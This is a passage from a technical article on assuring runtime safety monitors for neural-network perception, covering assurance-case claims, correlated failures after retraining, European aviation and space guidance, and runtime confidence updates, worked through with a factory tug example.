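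Voting still helped, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 with five solutions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Hatton, who likewise concluded that several versions of conventional software can be worth having even when their failures are not independent.

Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues, which found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An engineer can estimate Ghanem's ratio for joint failures by dividing a monitor's miss rate on one network's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. If those rates are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the monitor shares the network's blind spots and is not merely weak.

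### The price of separation

Separating a monitor from its network should help when the network changes, but none of these tests evaluated a monitor before and after its network was retrained. The tests therefore measured the drawbacks of separation much better than the benefit.

A monitor that doesn't reuse the network's work can need a lot of computation, because it has to interpret the image again. An energy score needs only one short formula once the logits are available. *DUO* runs its diffusion model 197 times per image, which takes 0.28 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. The drone's network handled up to 15 images per second, and at that rate about four new images would arrive while the monitor scored one. Among earlier diffusion methods, the runner-up in accuracy took 9.48 seconds per image and another took more than three minutes. Two others took only 0.15 and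 0.29 seconds but had lower average AUROCs. Training the diffusion model also requires many familiar images. Checks on height or brightness need almost no computation, but they cover fewer kinds of failure.

Accuracy is harder to compare because most of these studies used different data and definitions of success. The runway study, however, tested its monitors on the same images. On ordinary images, the operating-condition monitor raised 3.5 false alarms for each error caught and the image-property monitor raised 3.7, compared with 1.7 for the box monitor, which reads the network's activations. The two monitors that don't read activations therefore discarded roughly twice as many correct predictions for each wrong one they removed. Dario and colleagues consider the availability of even the individual monitors, including the box monitor, too low for safety-critical use.

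## What an assurance case can claim about the monitor alone

Before a monitor goes into service, its engineers have to convince others, such as a regulator or a customer, that the system can rely on it. They often use an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how the parts of a case fit together. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence, such as test results, supports the lowest-level claims, and the argument builds from those to a top claim, for example that a vehicle is safe enough for one site. Retraining the network makes some of the evidence out of date without immediately invalidating the whole case, and an engineer has to trace which claims depended on that evidence.

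The statement "the monitor is assured" combines four claims that need different evidence:

1. *Code*: the monitor's code meets its specification.
2. *Isolation*: faults in the network's software cannot corrupt the monitor.
3. *Detection*: the monitor detects what it should at a stated rate.
4. *System*: with the monitor in place, the whole system is safe enough.

Suppose a tug pulls trolleys around a factory yard. A network classifies the camera view ahead as "clear", "person" or "vehicle", and two monitors check it. One rejects an image if the network's penultimate-layer features are too far, in Mahalanobis distance, from every class. The other uses only lidar and stops the tug if anything solid is within the tug's stopping distance. The table shows what happens to each claim if engineers retrain the network but don't change either monitor.

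| Claim | Mahalanobis detector | Lidar monitor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Stands if the features keep the same format | Stands | Reviews, code analysis, tests with known answers |
| Isolation | Stands if the new network needs no more memory or time | The same, if they share a computer | Analysis of shared resources, deliberately injected faults |
| Detection | Needs new evidence | Stands for objects of a stated size, but not for a share of the network's errors | Tests on familiar and unfamiliar images, or with real obstacles |
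| System | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence | Joint tests of network, monitor and fallback |

### What each claim rests on

Bloomfield and Rushby separate correctness (the code matches its specification) from intent (the specification achieves what the system requires). Correctness is easy to establish for the Mahalanobis detector, as it is for the energy score, and retraining does not affect it. Intent is much harder to establish, because no test of the code can confirm that a large distance indicates an image the tug should not act on.

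Isolation concerns software faults and shared resources. Suppose a fault makes one feature "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result. The Mahalanobis distance is then also "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic any test of whether it is above or below a threshold returns false. Code that rejects images whose distance is above the threshold will therefore accept this image, while code that accepts only images whose distance is below the threshold will reject it. An engineer can fix this once for every future network. But isolation does not protect against features that are valid numbers and still misleading.

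The assurance case can keep the lidar monitor's detection claim because engineers can state it without mentioning the network. They might claim, for example, that the monitor detects 99.9% of solid objects at least 30 centimetres high within ten metres. They still have to show that this is true. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes TIGARS, a British and Japanese project that fitted a golf cart with cameras, lidar and a learned object detector. The lidar was part of the cart's safety monitor and covered the camera's blind spot. In a test room, the lidar failed to detect an obstacle in that blind spot, or measured its distance poorly, although this problem had not appeared in the simulator.

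The golf cart also had a less obvious dependence. It gave priority to the lidar's distance measurement as long as the object detector reported a vehicle. A monitor with this kind of rule has its own sensor, but the network's output determines when that sensor's measurement takes priority. An engineer has to check for such rules before claiming separation for the tug's lidar monitor.

The system claim needs new evidence for both monitors. In the driving simulation, coverage fell while the monitor's code and sensor stayed the same. The system claim also depends on the fallback. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, point out that a fairly simple system can brake a vehicle to a standstill, but standing still may not be safest on a highway or a runway.

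### Simple guards or a trusted network

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of arguing that a system with learned components is safe. From the "dependability" perspective, engineers place little or no trust in the learned component and surround it with simpler "guards" that they understand almost completely. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, they claim some assurance for the learned component itself, based on how they developed, analysed and tested it. Most real designs combine the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby concentrate on the first.

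Their preference has a statistical basis. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. If they were already 95% confident, from understanding the design, that it contains no dangerous faults, then after the same test it will probably run for about another 10*n* hours without failing. This reasoning may not apply to learned components, because nobody understands their behaviour well enough to justify the initial confidence.

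For the tug, then, the lidar monitor's design argument and test hours still apply when the network changes, while the retrained network has no test hours yet. If a monitor is simple enough to be possibly perfect, the assurance case can also use Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which does not assume that the monitor and the network fail independently.

The approach works well when a simple measurement defines safety. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

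A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually only learned perception can provide. If the guard checks the car's planned actions against the network's own perception of the road, it will miss any pedestrian the network missed. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards use no AI in perception or action. The tug's lidar monitor could meet that condition, but the Mahalanobis detector could not.

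Simple braking systems avoid learned perception but address only some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. However, a car can do little except brake or swerve in the last second before a crash, so a guard may not need to identify what kind of accident is coming. This argument still requires evidence that the guard will choose the right response every time.

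Checking perception for consistency does not fully solve the problem either. A system can use its current picture of the road to predict the next sensor readings and treat a large prediction error as a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this design but describe a case in which it fails. If the system cannot detect white trucks against clouds, it leaves them out of both its picture of the road and its predictions. The predictions then match its interpretation of the sensor readings, so it raises no warning before the collision.

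### Diversity, layers and narrow domains

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest three ways to reduce the trust placed in learned guards, the first of which is diversity. They expect it to help, but they call it naive to multiply the failure rates of separately developed systems, because nobody can feasibly validate that the failures are independent.

Diverse systems also have to be combined. If the network and its monitor interpret the road differently, either may be wrong, and merging their interpretations can introduce new faults. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors detected her, but the car repeatedly changed its classification of her between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, so it never established where she was heading.

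The second remedy, layered guards, comes from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift, and a highly assured shutdown system acts last. In a car, a learned safety system could sit between the learned driving system and a simple emergency brake. The safety system would make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate, and the claim that the car is safe would rest on the brake. Suppose the driving system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car abruptly, but the safety system could change lanes before that became necessary.

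Layering lets engineers use an activation-reading detector without relying on it for the safety claim. On the tug, the Mahalanobis detector could slow the vehicle when images look unfamiliar, and engineers would claim only that this reduces emergency stops. If retraining made the detector worse, the tug would stop abruptly more often, but the lidar monitor would still prevent collisions with solid objects. This doesn't work for hazards the lidar monitor doesn't cover. If the tug also relied on the camera to avoid open pits, the safety claim for pits would depend on the network and its detector.

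The third remedy is to divide the operating conditions into narrow domains, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, and give each its own simple guard. Forward radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a guard for highways could look further ahead and reduce speed. A separate selector has to recognise the current domain and choose the guard, and the selector needs assurance too. Retraining the driving network would not change these guards, but if the selector were a learned network, retraining it could cause it to choose the wrong guard.

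### New errors in a better network

The TIGARS project similarly recommends using diverse components and safety monitors, but warns engineers not to assume that these will fail independently. It advises them to estimate the correlation between failures from experimental data where possible.

Bloomfield and colleagues also measured what they call regression faults, inputs that a network gets right before retraining and wrong afterwards. They trained a network to classify computer communication sessions as clean or as attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. On 170,603 test sessions, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, so its errors fell from about 3,900 to about 1,700. But 784 of the errors after retraining, nearly half, were on sessions it had previously classified correctly.

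Engineers measured the monitor's coverage before those 784 errors existed, so the old figure does not reflect how the monitor handles them. One experiment on network traffic cannot show how large the share would be for an image classifier. The same mechanism applies to other networks, though, because retraining changes weights that a network uses for many inputs at once.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this could affect a car with a separate lidar. A retrained camera network may stop detecting a kind of object that the lidar also misses. The camera network and the lidar then have a common failure, even though the network is better on average and the lidar is unchanged. They did not test for this, but said their observations gave no reason to rule it out.

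### Binding rules and guidance

The binding texts on AI in European aviation are still general (EASA, 2026). The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with obligations that apply in phases, amends the EU's basic regulation on aviation safety. The more detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness are a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's concept papers, including Issue 2 of March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026, are guidance.

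The conference paper gives independent checking a formal role, but for AI tools used by aviation organisations, not for monitors on aircraft. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, EASA expects them to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By that standard, an OOD detector would not be enough on its own, because accepting an image as familiar does not verify the network's answer.

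CoDANN II takes a firmer position on monitors, but it is a project report and is not binding. Cima and colleagues conclude that a monitor with a fallback cannot be a general alternative to safety guarantees for the network. Recognising danger may require a system as complex as the network, and engineers would then probably do better to put that complexity into the network. Even a perfect monitor would not show that the network does its job, because it would show only that the network's failures can be detected.

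They therefore treat the network, its tracking software and its OOD detector as one unit with a high assurance level, which an outer safety monitor cannot lower. This fits the technical coupling, since retraining the network would reopen the assessment of the whole unit. But it conflicts with ASTM F3269-17, an American standard for unmanned aircraft in which a trusted monitor and recovery system bound the behaviour of an untrusted function. Bloomfield and Rushby cite that standard as an endorsement of their approach, but Cima and colleagues note that EASA does not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

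EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have also been developing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. As the ASTM example shows, publication alone would not let a manufacturer in Europe use the standard to show compliance. The regulator would also have to accept it for that purpose.

Space guidance gives monitors more credit. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which sets standards for European space projects, recommends a "safety cage", a set of rules that block or replace a network's output before it can cause a catastrophe. ECSS puts software involved in a potentially catastrophic function in category A, the strictest, unless a hardware backup, an operating procedure or other category A software compensates for its failures. In that case, the software moves down to category B.

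The handbook does not cover machine learning in category A, so under its guidance a learned detector could not be the software that moves a network out of that category. ECSS says this more bluntly: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." For category B, it recommends sharing as little hardware as possible between the network and the cage and preventing failures from spreading between them. It also tells engineers to consider how updating the network would affect the cage.

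The two European documents disagree less than they seem to, because they address different tasks. One of the handbook's examples is a network that controls the pressure in propulsion pipes, where a simple rule can block any command above the pipes' limit. Cima and colleagues discuss detecting other aircraft in camera images, where no such rule exists. The tug's lidar monitor resembles the pressure rule, while its Mahalanobis detector handles a problem more like aircraft detection.

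ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its concept of freedom from interference closely matches the isolation claim. But a classifier that misreads a foggy image may not be malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limits, and the 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. An engineer who has shown freedom from interference therefore still has to support the detection and system claims separately.

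### One retraining, item by item

Suppose the tug already works at night, but its training set contains only daytime images, so its detector rejects most night images. The team adds 20,000 night images and retrains the classifier. The classes, the tug's routes and speed, and the code of both monitors stay the same.

| Item in the assurance case | Mahalanobis detector | Lidar monitor |
|---|---|---|
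| Code tests | Keep, but check the feature format | Keep |
| Isolation analysis | Keep if memory use and timing have not grown | Keep on the same condition |
| Class means and covariance | Recompute from the new network's features | None |
| Threshold | Reset on familiar images, by day and night | Keep |
| False alarm rate | Measure again | Keep |
| Detection of unfamiliar images, or of solid objects | Revise the test set and measure again | Keep |
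| Share of the network's errors caught | Measure again | Measure again |
| Joint failure rate and system claim | Recalculate | Recalculate |

The order matters because the threshold depends on the new means and covariance, and the false alarm and miss rates depend on the threshold. The team also needs separate images for each stage, because a threshold will look better than it is on the images used to set it. Detectors vary so much across training recipes that refitting may not restore the old miss rate, so the team has to be ready to choose another detector.

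The team needs to revise the test set because night images are no longer out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose the old OOD test set had 1,000 images, 300 of them taken at night. The refitted detector rejects 630 of the other 700 and only 15 of the night images, which it should now accept. If the team kept the old labels, it would report a detection rate of 645 in 1,000, or 64.5%, when the correct rate is 630 in 700, or 90%. A team that reused the old detector would see it reject most night images and might mistake this for good performance.

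Measuring the share of errors a monitor catches takes more labelled images as the network improves. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of errors, the team needs at least 29 independent errors, and the monitor must catch them all. (If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of catching all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%.) A network that errs on 1% of images produces 29 errors in about 2,900 labelled images. If retraining cuts its error rate to 0.1%, the team needs about 29,000. The team should also list the images that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, and check separately how many of those errors the monitor catches.

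Repeating old tests in simulation may not isolate the effect of retraining. Timing problems in the TIGARS simulator made runs of the same software differ, so Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a different result after an update may not come from the update. The tug's team could first run the old version several times to learn how much its results vary.

The ECSS handbook recommends adding a penalty during training when the network's outputs come close to the cage's limits, so that the network learns to avoid them. As with a controller that loses reward for every alert, this should make the network safer but could lower the cage's coverage, so a team that follows this advice should not reuse a coverage figure from before the change.

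For updates in service, the handbook describes shadow deployment, in which the new algorithm runs alongside the old one while the system uses only the old one's output. On the tug, the shadow version would have to include both the new network and the refitted detector. Otherwise the team would be testing a pairing it doesn't intend to use. Giving the network, the statistics and the threshold a single version number would prevent someone from installing one without the others.

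### Updating confidence during operation

An assurance case usually records how confident its writers were before deployment. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose updating that confidence while the system runs. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2).

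Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before deployment, it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives belief of 0.956, disbelief of 0.043 and uncertainty of 0.001. They then increased the uncertainty to reflect doubts about the test data. In a driving simulator, they examined ten frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the network missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Ten frames without a violation add a little confidence. When violations occur, a second step immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

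Ordinary counting would react much more slowly, which matters after retraining. Suppose a new network finds only 80 of the next 100 cones. Adding these to the old totals gives 2,414 out of 2,540, or 95.0%, only slightly below the earlier 95.7% even though the new network's rate is 80%. The immediate penalty would reveal the problem sooner, but the old observations describe a different network and should not count as direct evidence about the new one. Herd and Heinemann list major software releases among the events that can trigger an update to a claim. For a detector that reads activations, retraining the network should be such an event even if the detector's own software has no new release.

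The method requires knowing when the network is wrong, which is easy in a simulator. On the real tug, nobody knows at the time that the classifier and its detector have both missed a person. The team can track how often the detector rejects images and how often the lidar monitor stops the tug after the detector has accepted the camera image. To find errors that both monitors missed, people would have to review recordings later. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a tug that follows the same trolley for a minute produces many similar frames.

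Monitors of operating conditions can become outdated, just as the drone's height limits can. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a running confidence score for a parking system from the state of its model, its data and conditions such as fog and light. They refine the permitted ranges of those conditions using simulated drives that show where the system fails. Retraining the network could make these ranges out of date, so engineers would have to run new simulations.
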